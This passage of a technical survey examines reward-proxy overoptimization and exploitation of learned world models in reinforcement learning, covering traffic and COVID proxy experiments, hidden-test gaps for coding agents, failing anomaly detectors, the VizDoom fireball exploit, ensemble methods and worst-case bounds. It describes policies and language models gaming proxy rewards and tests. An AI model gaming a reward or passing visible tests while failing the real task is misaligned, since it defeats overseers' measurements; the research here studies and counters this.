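- **Training time.** In Riverraid, more training on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement first raised true return and then lowered it. Larger networks had caused no fall with this proxy.
- **Action resolution.** In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to a multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps lowered true return, while proxy return stayed roughly constant.
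- **Observation quality.** In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the policy better information. True return fell slightly, with no clear change in proxy return.

The Riverraid result means a proxy that looks safe along one axis may fail along another. In the other two cases, someone watching only the proxy score would not have noticed any change.

More capable systems don't always have larger gaps. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. The agents differ in much more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimization pressure, which the traffic experiments were designed to do.

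*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an imperfect proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. A sufficiently capable agent given the same proxy would cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy contained an enormous amount of information about the true reward.

### Abrupt drops and the limits of extrapolation

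The four abrupt drops make it hard to predict a turning point from a smooth curve. Pan and colleagues call them *phase transitions* because the policy changes to a qualitatively different behaviour at some network size. Measurements of networks that all learn to merge are little help in predicting what happens once a network learns to block the ramp.

The van example shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The van's true return rises in a straight line up to the top edge, so a curve fitted to that stretch would predict a further rise. The analogy is only partial, because the van example moves one policy along a path, whereas a larger network may find behaviours that a smaller one cannot learn.

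It is harder to judge how abrupt the drops were. For the traffic and COVID tasks, the team's dataset contains only 10 to 23 clearly good or bad policies per task, so a steep but continuous decline could look like a jump. The changes in behaviour are stronger evidence of an abrupt shift than the shape of the plots. The curves of Gao and colleagues may be smoother partly because they are averages over many prompts. Each traffic task is more like a single prompt, and scores on a single prompt can also jump.

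Checking the correlation between proxy and true returns would have given little warning that true return would fall. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, both early in training and at its highest proxy score. The correlation was positive in every task except the traffic task that rewards average speed, and it was often strong even where true return later fell.

They also tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. A detector's score was its chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing scores 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

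*SimHack* (2026) reports more success in predicting when language models will start to exploit a reward. Its simulations, built from earlier reference runs, captured how the onset of exploitation shifted with model size, learning rate and other settings. This suggests that researchers may be able to predict an abrupt change once they have seen similar ones, which is a different task from predicting the first.

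### Staying close to known behaviour

Instead of stopping early, one can penalize a policy for moving away from a trusted one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied this in *Correlated Proxies*, using Pan's traffic, COVID and glucose environments, among others. Their proxies correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that an ordinary base policy visits. Under full optimization the correlation broke down, and true return fell below that of the base policy. Penalizing the χ² divergence between the trained and base policies' visit frequencies prevented this and let true return improve. The penalty applies to visit frequencies because a small change in actions can lead to very different states.

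Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the lowest true return consistent with a given correlation r. Let G be the policy's proxy gain over the base policy, and let D be the square root of the χ² divergence (without the factor of ½ used earlier). With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the true gain is at least

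rG − √(1 − r²) · √(D² − G²).

If r = 0.6 and D = 2, a proxy gain of G = 1.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38. With a proxy gain of 1.5 at the same distance, the worst case is a loss of 0.16. The worst-case true gain is positive only if G/D exceeds √(1 − r²), which is 0.8 here. This is the same as the early-stopping test, except that r replaces cos θ and distances are weighted by how often the base policy visits each state and action.

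Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. This is partly to be expected, since Liu and colleagues trained directly for the worst case.

Their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions that sometimes occur under the base policy. If ordinary drivers never stop on the ramp, a correlation measured from their driving sets no limit on how much harm stopping there could do.

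## Policies trained inside a learned simulator

In the traffic and COVID experiments, the simulator was correct by definition and only the reward was wrong. When a policy trains inside a learned dynamics model, the reward can be correct while the model wrongly predicts what the policy's actions will lead to.

### Dodging virtual fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured the gap between predicted and true return in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom. The player stands in a room and dodges fireballs from monsters on the far side. The return is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds), and the task counts as solved at an average of 750.

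Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another, the dynamics model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained the controller, a linear function with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the dynamics model, using an evolutionary algorithm to make the player survive longer.

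In early experiments, the controller learned movements that kept the virtual monsters from firing any fireballs during some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. These movements don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the dynamics model's internal memory as an input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements that led the model into states unlike its training data.

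To fix this, they made the virtual game more random. The dynamics model predicts a mixture of several normal distributions, so one can represent a monster that fires and another a monster that does nothing. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model samples less likely outcomes. The table shows the average score of a controller trained at each temperature, with the spread across games.

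| Temperature | Virtual score | Actual score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

Choosing the controller with the highest virtual score would mean choosing the one with the lowest actual score. At a temperature of 1.15, the gap is negative because the virtual game is harder than the real one. Fireballs move more erratically in the virtual game, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason.

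Temperature changes the game in which the controller trains, and so how exploitable the model is, but the same algorithm optimizes the same kind of controller in every row of the table. The table therefore doesn't show how the gap grows with optimization pressure, although it resembles a curve that would. At a temperature of 0.10, the virtual monsters don't fire, whatever the player does. An untrained controller would therefore also score close to 2,100, and almost the whole gap would exist before any optimization. The controller had nothing to learn from this game, which explains why it plays the real game about as badly as a random policy.

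At a temperature of 1, optimization may well have contributed to the gap. Measuring how much would require both scores at successive stages of evolution with the temperature held fixed, but the table gives only final scores.

The remedy also relied on measuring the true return. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best of the five temperatures only by playing 100 real games at each one. A developer who could not test in the real environment could not have chosen the temperature this way.

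### Policy updates inside one model and inside several

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues came closer to varying the pressure itself in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018). They trained simulated robots to swim, hop and run, and treated a standard physics simulator as the real environment. In each round, they ran the policy in the real environment for 3,000 time steps (6,000 for a humanoid), trained a network to model the dynamics from all the data so far, and then trained the policy inside that network. They supplied the true reward function, so only the dynamics could be wrong. Their optimizer, TRPO, limited each policy update to a KL distance of 0.01 nats, so the number of updates roughly measures the pressure within a round.

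When a single network simulated a swimming robot, the policy's predicted return rose towards the end of each round while its real return fell. This is the same kind of overoptimization as in the gold-model experiments, and it recurred even though every round added new data from the latest policy. Kurutach and colleagues plotted the two returns only for this robot and did not fit a formula to them.

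Ordinary precautions against overfitting did not solve the problem. The researchers stopped training the network when its error on held-out data stopped falling. Ending a round when the predicted return stopped rising on fresh starting positions helped only partly, because those predictions came from the same network and contained the same errors.

Their method, ME-TRPO, instead trains several networks on the same data, with different initial weights and a different order of examples. At every simulated step, it picks one network at random to predict the next state. After every five updates, it checks the share of networks in which the policy has improved, and it ends the round if that share stays at 70% or below. With five networks, the policy must therefore improve in at least four for the round to continue.

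Picking a new network at every step makes it harder for a policy to exploit one network's errors. Suppose an exploit gains 100 in one of five networks and loses 10 in each of the others. If a single network simulated each whole episode, the exploit would still raise the average return by 12, and the policy would learn it. If the exploit takes ten consecutive steps in the flawed network, picking a new network at each step reduces its chance of working to about one in ten million. In tests, keeping one network for a whole episode allowed overfitting. Averaging the networks' predictions did too, and a running robot called Half Cheetah trained this way got worse late in training.

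Performance improved as the number of networks rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably for robots with more complex dynamics. Coste and colleagues later found a similar benefit from ensembles of reward models. In both settings, an ensemble does not protect against errors that all its members share, and members trained on the same data probably share some.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried ending each round according to the real return, as if someone could observe it during training. This rule did worse than the ensemble's check, even though it stops near the turning point, because the policy explored too little and the next dynamics model then learned from poor data. When a system can keep collecting data, a little overoptimization can be useful because it takes the policy to places where the model is wrong, and data from those places correct the model. This benefit disappears if the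 model won't be retrained, and it may not justify the risk if real trials are dangerous.

### A limit on the gap

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a limit on how far the predicted return can exceed the true one. If η[π] is the true return of policy π and η̂[π] is its return in the model, then

η̂[π] − η[π] ≤ 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1−γ).

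The symbols have the following meanings:

- **r_max** is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can give.
- **ε_m** is the model's error on data from the policy that collected its training data. It measures how far the predicted distribution of the next state and reward lies from the true one, on average over the states this policy visits and at the worst time step.
- **ε_π** is the new policy's distance from the data-collecting policy. It compares their action probabilities in the state where they differ most.
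- **γ** is the discount factor, so 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon.

Both ε_m and ε_π are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The first term comes from running the model and the real environment side by side, with a chance of at most δ that they diverge at each step. The probability that they have diverged by step t is at most tδ, and their rewards then differ by at most 2·r_max. Adding up 2·r_max·tδ·γᵗ over all steps gives 2γ·r_max·δ/(1−γ)², which is the first term with δ = ε_m + 2ε_π.

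The distance between the new policy and the data-collecting policy counts twice because the proof makes two comparisons, each involving a change of policy. It first compares the new policy's true return with the data-collecting policy's true return, then compares the latter with the new policy's return in the model. Only the second comparison involves the model. The remaining term covers the immediate effect on reward of choosing a different action.

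Collecting the terms in ε_π gives a simpler expression for the same limit:

gap ≤ r_max·(2γ·ε_m + 4ε_π)/(1−γ)².

*Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (Park and Levine, 2023) states the limit in this form. Its version covers gaps in either direction and averages the policy's distance over states.

The formula allows for a gap even when ε_m is zero, because ε_m covers only the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The proof assumes nothing about the model's accuracy elsewhere, so any new action might lead to a state where the model is completely wrong.

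This caution makes the limit very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no gap can exceed 200. A model error of 0.001 by itself allows a gap of about 20. A policy distance ε_π of 0.01, or roughly one changed action in a hundred, allows a gap of 400, which is twice the largest possible gap. The limit is informative only if ε_π is below 0.005.

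Janner and colleagues measure the policy's distance by KL divergence and use Pinsker's inequality to bound total variation distance by √(KL/2). For a fixed model error, the upper bound on the gap therefore rises in proportion to d, the square root of KL distance, which is also the variable in the formulas of Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues, however, measure KL distance between whole responses and fit their curves to measurements, while here the KL distance is between choices of a single action and the linear relationship is a worst case. One ME-TRPO update of 0.01 nats already allows a total variation distance of 0.07, far above 0.005.

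### When a short simulation is worth using

Janner and colleagues' algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), limits the damage by using the model only for short stretches. It takes a state that the system has visited in the real environment and simulates k steps from there, a procedure known as a *rollout*. Let ε_m′ be the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. The limit for short rollouts then simplifies to

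gap ≤ 2·r_max·[ γᵏ·ε_π/(1−γ)² + k·ε_m′/(1−γ) ].

The first part falls as k grows, because earlier policies determined the starting states and a longer rollout depends less on where it started. The second part rises with k, because each simulated step can add an error.

Comparing k = 1 with k = 0 shows when the model is worth using at all. One simulated step lowers the limit exactly when the model's error, ε_m′, is smaller than the change in the policy, ε_π. If we know only the model's error on old data, ε_m, we have to replace ε_m′ with its worst-case value, ε_m + 2ε_π. This is always larger than ε_π, so the limit is lowest when we don't use the model.

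To justify using a learned model, Janner and colleagues had to measure its error on new policies. They trained a dynamics model on data from one policy, then continued to optimize the policy without retraining the model and recorded the model's error. The error rose with the policy's KL divergence from the data-collecting policy, but more slowly for models trained on more data. MBPO's case for short rollouts thus depends on how well a particular model generalizes, which can't be derived from the theorem.

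### Predicted and real returns after training

Janner and colleagues compared rollout lengths on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose task lasts 1,000 steps. The best schedule gradually lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15. Keeping them at 1 step gave much of the same benefit. At 200 steps, the model was still reasonably accurate but the policy did worse. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

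They then ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment, and its returns in the two were highly correlated. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. Their models for other robots were not necessarily as accurate, but they tended to underestimate returns, so the gap was usually negative.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparison uses cumulative returns, and two totals that both rise with every hop will correlate even if one rises much faster. The tendency to underestimate returns on several robots is better evidence against exploitation, since a policy that exploited its model would have a higher predicted return than real return.

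Park and Levine found large positive gaps under harsher conditions. They trained their models on exploration data before specifying a task, then trained policies on simulated runs of up to 200 steps without collecting more real data. They optimized the policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which MBPO also uses, and penalized states on which an ensemble of models disagreed. Despite the penalty, policies trained in ordinary dynamics models often had a much lower real return than the models predicted.

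They propose restricting what the robot can do instead. Some movements of Ant, a four-legged robot, make it tumble in ways that are very hard to predict. Their method learns a new set of actions that excludes these movements but still reaches as many different states as possible. This makes the robot's behavior easier to model, but the robot loses some abilities. The method therefore adds a term for the lost abilities to the limit on the gap, while reducing the model error. With this restriction, predicted returns were only modestly above real ones, and the real returns were higher than with ordinary models.

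DADS, an earlier method, also restricts actions and had similarly small gaps. But its true returns were far lower, because it covered too few of the robot's possible behaviors. The gap and the true return therefore need to be reported separately, because a robot that learned only to stand still might have no gap.

Larger networks did not solve the problem either. Park and Levine widened the hidden layers of ordinary dynamics models from 256 units to 2,048 and found that much of the prediction error remained, even though the environments were deterministic. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger reward models were more robust. The two findings are not directly comparable, because Park and Levine measured average prediction error, not the gap after optimization.

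Fresh data, rather than rollout length, could explain much of the difference between the MBPO results and those of Park and Levine. MBPO keeps collecting real data and retraining its model, whereas Park and Levine's policies could do neither. New labels in each round similarly narrowed the gap for Wolf and colleagues.

A penalty for uncertainty may also matter less when the learned predictions are accurate. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) removed such a penalty from a planner that chooses actions by searching in a learned model. Scores fell slightly on three of four tasks and rose on the other. They attribute this result to how small the errors were in the values the planner relied on.

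### Predicted returns that are too low

An underestimate can be just as harmful as an overestimate. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) investigates seven robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite on which MBPO often does no better than an untrained policy. On OpenAI Gym, which uses the same physics engine, MBPO matches or beats SAC trained without a dynamics model. The paper's simulated rollouts were only one step long, so errors could not build up across steps.

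They looked most closely at a task in which a humanoid has to stand. MBPO's networks predict the reward together with the change in the robot's state. The two quantities had very different scales, so training did little to reduce errors in the reward, and the predicted rewards clustered near zero. Simulated steps made up 95% of the data used to train the value function, which estimates future returns.

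If the true reward is 0.8 at every step and the model always predicts 0, training on 95% simulated data gives an average reward of 0.04. At γ = 0.99, the value function would settle near 4 instead of 80. If the model predicts nearly the same reward for good and bad actions, the policy also gets little information about which to prefer.

A further problem was that predicting the change in state, rather than the next state, made the model's predictions much more uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put states and rewards on a common scale and had the model predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and kept its strong results on Gym. Either change alone left returns low.

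The two tasks that still failed both use a hopping robot. Removing a contact sensor, whose readings change abruptly, let MBPO match SAC on one task but not the other.

Some of the plots supporting the diagnosis show a single run on the standing task. The repair worked on five tasks, with six runs each, which is stronger evidence that the diagnosis was right.

In these failures, the predicted return was too low and the true return hardly rose, so they involve neither model exploitation nor overoptimization. They also make a negative gap less reassuring, because MBPO tended to underestimate returns on the tasks where Janner and colleagues found that it worked well, and underestimated them severely on a task where it learned nothing.

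### Why accuracy on old data says little

Developers usually test a dynamics model on data held out from training. Those data come from the same policies as the training data, so the test estimates ε_m but does not account for the change in policy. Suppose a model is always wrong in one situation and perfect in all others, and the data-collecting policy encounters that situation once in 1,000 steps. The measured error will be 0.1%. If the wrong prediction is favourable, optimization will steer the policy towards that situation. For a policy that spends half its time there, the model will be wrong on 50% of steps, 500 times the measured rate.

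Best-of-n can multiply the error by at most n, as in Huang and colleagues' bound, but a trained policy has no such limit unless the designer keeps its visit frequencies close to the old policy's.

An inaccurate model can still produce a good policy, however. Ha and Schmidhuber's model could not keep track of the number of monsters, but the controller trained in it at a temperature of 1.15 beat the best score on the game's public leaderboard (820). A model's errors matter when the optimizer can gain from them, and average error on old data doesn't measure that. A more relevant test is to run the optimized policy in the real environment and check the model's predictions there, though this uses some of the real trials that the model was meant to save.

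### Robot world models as evaluators

Some robotics researchers now evaluate policies with world models that generate video. Given the first camera images and the planned movements, the model predicts what the cameras would show, so an evaluator can judge success without running the robot.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, with few missed grasps or dropped objects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *DreamTrue* that a model trained on such data may show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. Such errors make a policy look better than it is.

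Model errors can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of attempts and fails only by dropping objects, which the model predicts correctly. Another succeeds in 60% and fails only by missing the object, which the model always predicts as a successful grasp. In the model, the better policy scores 70% and the worse one 100%. Optimizing a policy in this model would therefore favor missing objects over dropping them, because the model counts misses as successes.

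Li and colleagues tested several models on movements outside the recorded data. They created 160 of these movements from 54 tasks by shifting the final position of the robot's hand in recorded movements and computing a new path to it. Three people judged by majority vote whether each generated video showed physically implausible interactions. The table compares these results with each model's accuracy on recorded movements, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the generated and real video. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

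| World model | PSNR on recorded movements | Videos of altered movements with an interaction defect |
|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.17 | 48.12% |
| DreamDojo | 19.27 | 16.25% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.91 | 7.50% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.72 | 54.38% |
| DreamTrue before reinforcement learning | 22.66 | 48.12% |
| DreamTrue after reinforcement learning | 23.06 | 6.25% |

A model's accuracy on recorded movements poorly predicted how it behaved on altered ones. Before reinforcement learning, DreamTrue matched real video better than any of the four rival models, but almost half of its videos of altered movements had a defect. GE-Sim 2.0 was less accurate on recorded movements, but only 7.5% of its videos of altered movements had a defect.

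No real video shows what would have followed an altered movement, so Li and colleagues could not train on the correct outcome. Instead, people labelled visible defects in videos from several world models, and a reward model learned to predict their labels. Reinforcement learning then made DreamTrue more likely to generate videos with a low predicted defect rate. The world model was itself optimized against a learned reward model, so it had the same risk of overoptimization as a language model trained this way. The human check suggests that the training helped, since the number of videos with an interaction defect fell from 77 to 10. Human results cover only two stages of training, so we can't tell whether the rate was lower at some point in between.

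A plausible video can still predict the wrong outcome. If the model generates a realistic video of the robot missing an object that the real robot would have grasped, an annotator sees no defect, but the predicted success rate is too low. To measure the gap for a policy, researchers would have to compare its success rate in the model with its success rate on a real robot.

The procedure that generated the altered movements also ignored the model's errors, whereas an optimizer favours movements that the model overestimates. If each movement had an independent 6.25% chance of producing a false success, a planner that tried 50 movements would find at least one false success about 96% of the time.

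## Planning depth and model error

If a learned dynamics model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, about 90% of its 10-step predictions will be free of errors, but only about 37% of its 100-step predictions will be. Planners still have a good reason to look far ahead. A driver who considers only the next junction may take the emptiest road, even if it leads to a closed bridge. Considering the whole route avoids the bridge, but requires relying on a forecast of traffic an hour from now.

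A planner can look less far ahead by simulating fewer steps or by using a smaller discount factor γ. The effective horizon h is 1/(1−γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task itself has an effective horizon of 100 steps, planning with a perfect model and a shorter horizon h lowers the true return by at most 100 − h. The actual loss depends on the environment, and it is zero even at h = 1 if actions affect only the immediate reward. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards and the dynamics that limit the loss when the model is accurate.

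With an imperfect model, a longer horizon also has a cost, which can grow with the square of h.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result on this cost is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Let δ be the model's largest error in any state and for any action, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If the reward function is correct, then for every policy

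|predicted return − true return| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)² = δ·h(h−1).

The proof takes three steps.

1. At each step, the model puts at most δ of the probability on the wrong next states.
2. All returns lie between 0 and h, so being in the wrong state changes the future return by at most h. The error from this one step is therefore at most γδh, where γ appears because the future return starts one step later.
3. Any remaining error comes from later steps. If E is the largest error from any starting state, then E ≤ γδh + γE. Solving for E gives E ≤ γδh/(1−γ) = γδh².

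One factor of h is the maximum loss from a single error, and the other is the number of steps at which an error can occur.

Janner and colleagues proved a bound that also grows with the square of the horizon, but theirs includes a term for the policy's distance from the policy that collected the data. The simulation lemma doesn't need that term because δ covers every state and action, including those missing from the data. For the same reason, nobody can measure δ from the data alone.

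Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the proof overcounts. It adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, so after 1/δ steps the total exceeds 100%. They instead track how much probability the predicted and true distributions still share. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the shared probability survives each step, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With a correct reward function, the limit becomes

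h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ),

which is the original limit divided by 1 + (h−1)δ. The table compares the two for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon h | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit | Lobel and Parr's limit as a share of the largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 16% |
| 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 | 33% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 200 | 398 | 133 | 67% |

Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples both limits. The original limit soon becomes useless at longer horizons, and at 200 steps it is twice the largest possible return. The square law therefore applies only while δh is small.

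Lobel and Parr's limit is the smallest that holds for every model. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down, with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, and its model omits breakdowns. At an effective horizon of 100, the model predicts a return of 100 but the true return is 50.3, so the error equals the limit.

A policy chosen with the model can have a true return below the best policy's by up to twice the model's maximum error in evaluating a single policy. This is because the model's estimate may be too low by that maximum for the best policy and too high by the same amount for the chosen one.

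### Planning loss with few samples

If a short horizon can miss later rewards and a long one can amplify errors, the best horizon may lie in between. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) by separating the task's discount from the planner's. They define *planning loss* as the true return of the best possible policy minus the true return of the policy that looks best in the learned model under the planner's discount. Both returns are measured in the real environment with the task's discount. Planning loss therefore differs from the gap between proxy return and true return, which compares two scores for the same policy.

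The experiment used 1,000 random environments with 10 states and two actions, in which each action could lead to five of the states. The task's discount was 0.99, for an effective horizon of 100. The datasets for each environment contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of 10 random actions each. The learned model used the observed frequencies as its probabilities. With five runs, it had an average of only 2.5 observations per state-action pair. Planning in each model was exact, so a limited search could not have caused any of the loss.

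Planning loss fell as the planner's discount rose from 0, then rose again before the discount reached 0.99. On average, the best discount was between about 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps in a task with a horizon of 100. The best discount increased with the amount of data in almost every environment.

These horizons are probably shorter than a typical task needs. In a random environment, an action's influence on the state fades within a few steps, so a planner gains little by planning further ahead. A robot that must cross a room to reach a charger would lose much more return with a three-step horizon.

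In a related test, Jiang and colleagues plotted both predicted and true returns against the planner's discount. They scored every policy with the task's discount of 0.99, so predicted and true returns had the same units. As the planner's discount increased, predicted return kept rising, while true return rose and then fell. With more data, true return peaked at a longer horizon. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for reward models, using KL distance instead of planning horizon as the measure of pressure. The effect in Jiang and colleagues' test was modest, with average returns all between about 70 and 82 out of a possible 100.

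The horizon also mattered when the simulator was accurate but the planner could only sample from it. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible futures from simulated runs, on a task in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated runs per decision, an intermediate depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. Sampling errors thus had a similar effect to errors from scarce data.

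MBPO's short rollouts follow the same logic, although they limit the length of each simulation and not the discount.

### A longer horizon allows more policies

Jiang and colleagues explain the U-shape as overfitting. A statistical model with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise in its training data, and a planner with a long horizon can similarly choose a policy that looks good only because of noise in the learned model.

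One way to measure how planning depth affects the range of policies a planner might choose is to fix the rewards and count the policies that are optimal for at least one possible set of transition probabilities. When the discount factor γ is 0, only one policy qualifies, barring ties, because the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the model's predictions. As γ grows, policies can join this set but none leave it. For γ close to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that some states offer a higher reward than others. With 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

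The set never loses members because slowing down the environment can cancel out a longer horizon. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. If the environment now stays in its current state with probability 0.89 at each step and otherwise behaves as before, the same policy is optimal at γ = 0.9, where the planner looks five times as far ahead.

A larger set makes selection riskier, as drawing more samples does in best-of-n. A longer horizon also makes the errors in predicted return larger.

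Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on planning loss that includes both effects. If the model has n observations of every state and action, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and h₀ is the task's own effective horizon, then with probability at least 1 − q

planning loss ≤ (h₀ − h) + 2h² · √( log(2|S||A||Π|/q) / 2n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The first part is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it falls steadily as h grows. The second part rises at least as fast as h².

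The formula has the right shape, but it is far too pessimistic to be used for choosing a horizon. For an environment of the size used in the experiments, with q = 5% and all 1,024 policies in the set, a horizon of 10 minimizes the limit only with about 11,000 observations of each state and action. In the experiments, a handful of observations were enough to make it worthwhile to plan beyond the immediate reward.

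Cross-validation is a more practical way to choose the discount. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, planned in a model built from two of them, and evaluated the policy in a model built from the third. This gave a planning loss close to that of the best fixed discount at every dataset size. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's choice of temperature, the method needs no further trials in the real environment. But like an ensemble, it does not protect against errors that all the models share.

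### Borrowing data from related tasks

If model error limits the best planning horizon, a more accurate model should lengthen it, even without more data from the current task. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a series of 15 related tasks with the same rewards but slightly different dynamics. For each task, the agent had only five observations of each state-action pair. It combined these with the average of its models from earlier tasks, giving the average more weight when the tasks were more alike.

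When the agent had seen few tasks, it did best with a discount below 0.5. After more tasks, the best discount rose above 0.7, which lengthened the effective horizon from under 2 steps to over 3. The task's own discount was again 0.99. When the tasks had little in common, the average model helped little and the best discount stayed near 0.5.

Khetarpal and colleagues also tried raising the discount automatically as tasks accumulated. One schedule, based on their version of the bound on planning loss, outperformed the best fixed discount chosen in hindsight. But it needed a starting value, and their recommended range comes from discounts that had worked in the same kind of environment, so a developer facing a new kind of task would have to find that value first.

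### The safe-horizon theorem

A small error in predicted return is harmless if the model still ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by rankings: a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true. Such reversals are almost unavoidable, even among policies that are close to optimal, but many of them are too small to matter. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε. Let J be the true return and Ĵ the predicted one. The model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

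J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε.

The policy with the higher return in the model has the lower return in the real environment, and the two policies' returns differ by more than ε in both the model and the environment.

The safe-horizon theorem gives a horizon up to which this can't happen. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest model error δ, it is

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

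If the effective horizon is at most H, the model is not ε-exploitable.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's bound on prediction error. Adding the two inequalities in the definition shows that the prediction errors for π and π′ sum to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. This is impossible if the bound is ε or less. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula.

Let ε = 1, the largest reward available in a single step. If δ = 0.01, then √(4ε/δ) = 20 and H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. If δ = 0.0025, the square root is 40 and H = 21 steps. Cutting the model's error δ to a quarter therefore nearly doubles the safe horizon. A simpler and slightly stricter rule, h < √(ε/δ), gives limits of 10 and 20 steps.

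The guarantee covers every policy, however the planner found it, so more search can't invalidate it. It assumes a finite number of states and actions and a correct reward function. It also depends on δ, the error in the worst state, which the agent may never have visited.

Even within the safe horizon, planning can lose more than ε in return. Suppose a robot can work in two ways, and a breakdown ends all further reward. The real and predicted risks of a breakdown are each either zero or 1% per step, and the effective horizon is 11.

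| | Reward per step | Real risk | Predicted risk | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 0 | 1% | 11 | 10 |
| Method B | 0.91 | 1% | 0 | 9.1 | 10.01 |

The planner chooses method B and loses 1.9. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the model's margin in favor of B is only 0.01 and the definition requires both margins to exceed ε. Lobel and Parr's factor of two implies a weaker guarantee, that the loss is at most 2ε.

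### How loose the limits are

These results are all worst-case bounds, so they show how bad a model with a given error could be, not how bad a typical one is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its limit with actual results for four pairs of true and learned dynamics. Each environment has three states and an effective horizon of 10, so no return can exceed 10.

| Largest model error δ | Largest actual ε-exploitation | Limit from the theorem | Limit from the square-root rule |
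|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 | 40 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |

The theorem's limit is about twice the actual value in the most favourable case and 13 times the actual value in another. In two cases, the model never reversed a ranking. The square-root rule gives limits above 10, which is larger than any possible difference in return. The size of the error also predicted the harm poorly, since the model with an error of 0.81 was much less exploitable than the one with an error of 0.64.

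These examples are a harsh test because the errors are far larger than a developer would accept, and the limits are most informative when δ is small. They are also mild in one respect, since the policies use the same action probabilities in every state, and a wider choice of policies might reveal larger reversals. No tighter limit holds in general, because some models reach the theorem's limit.

### Whether compounding error is to blame

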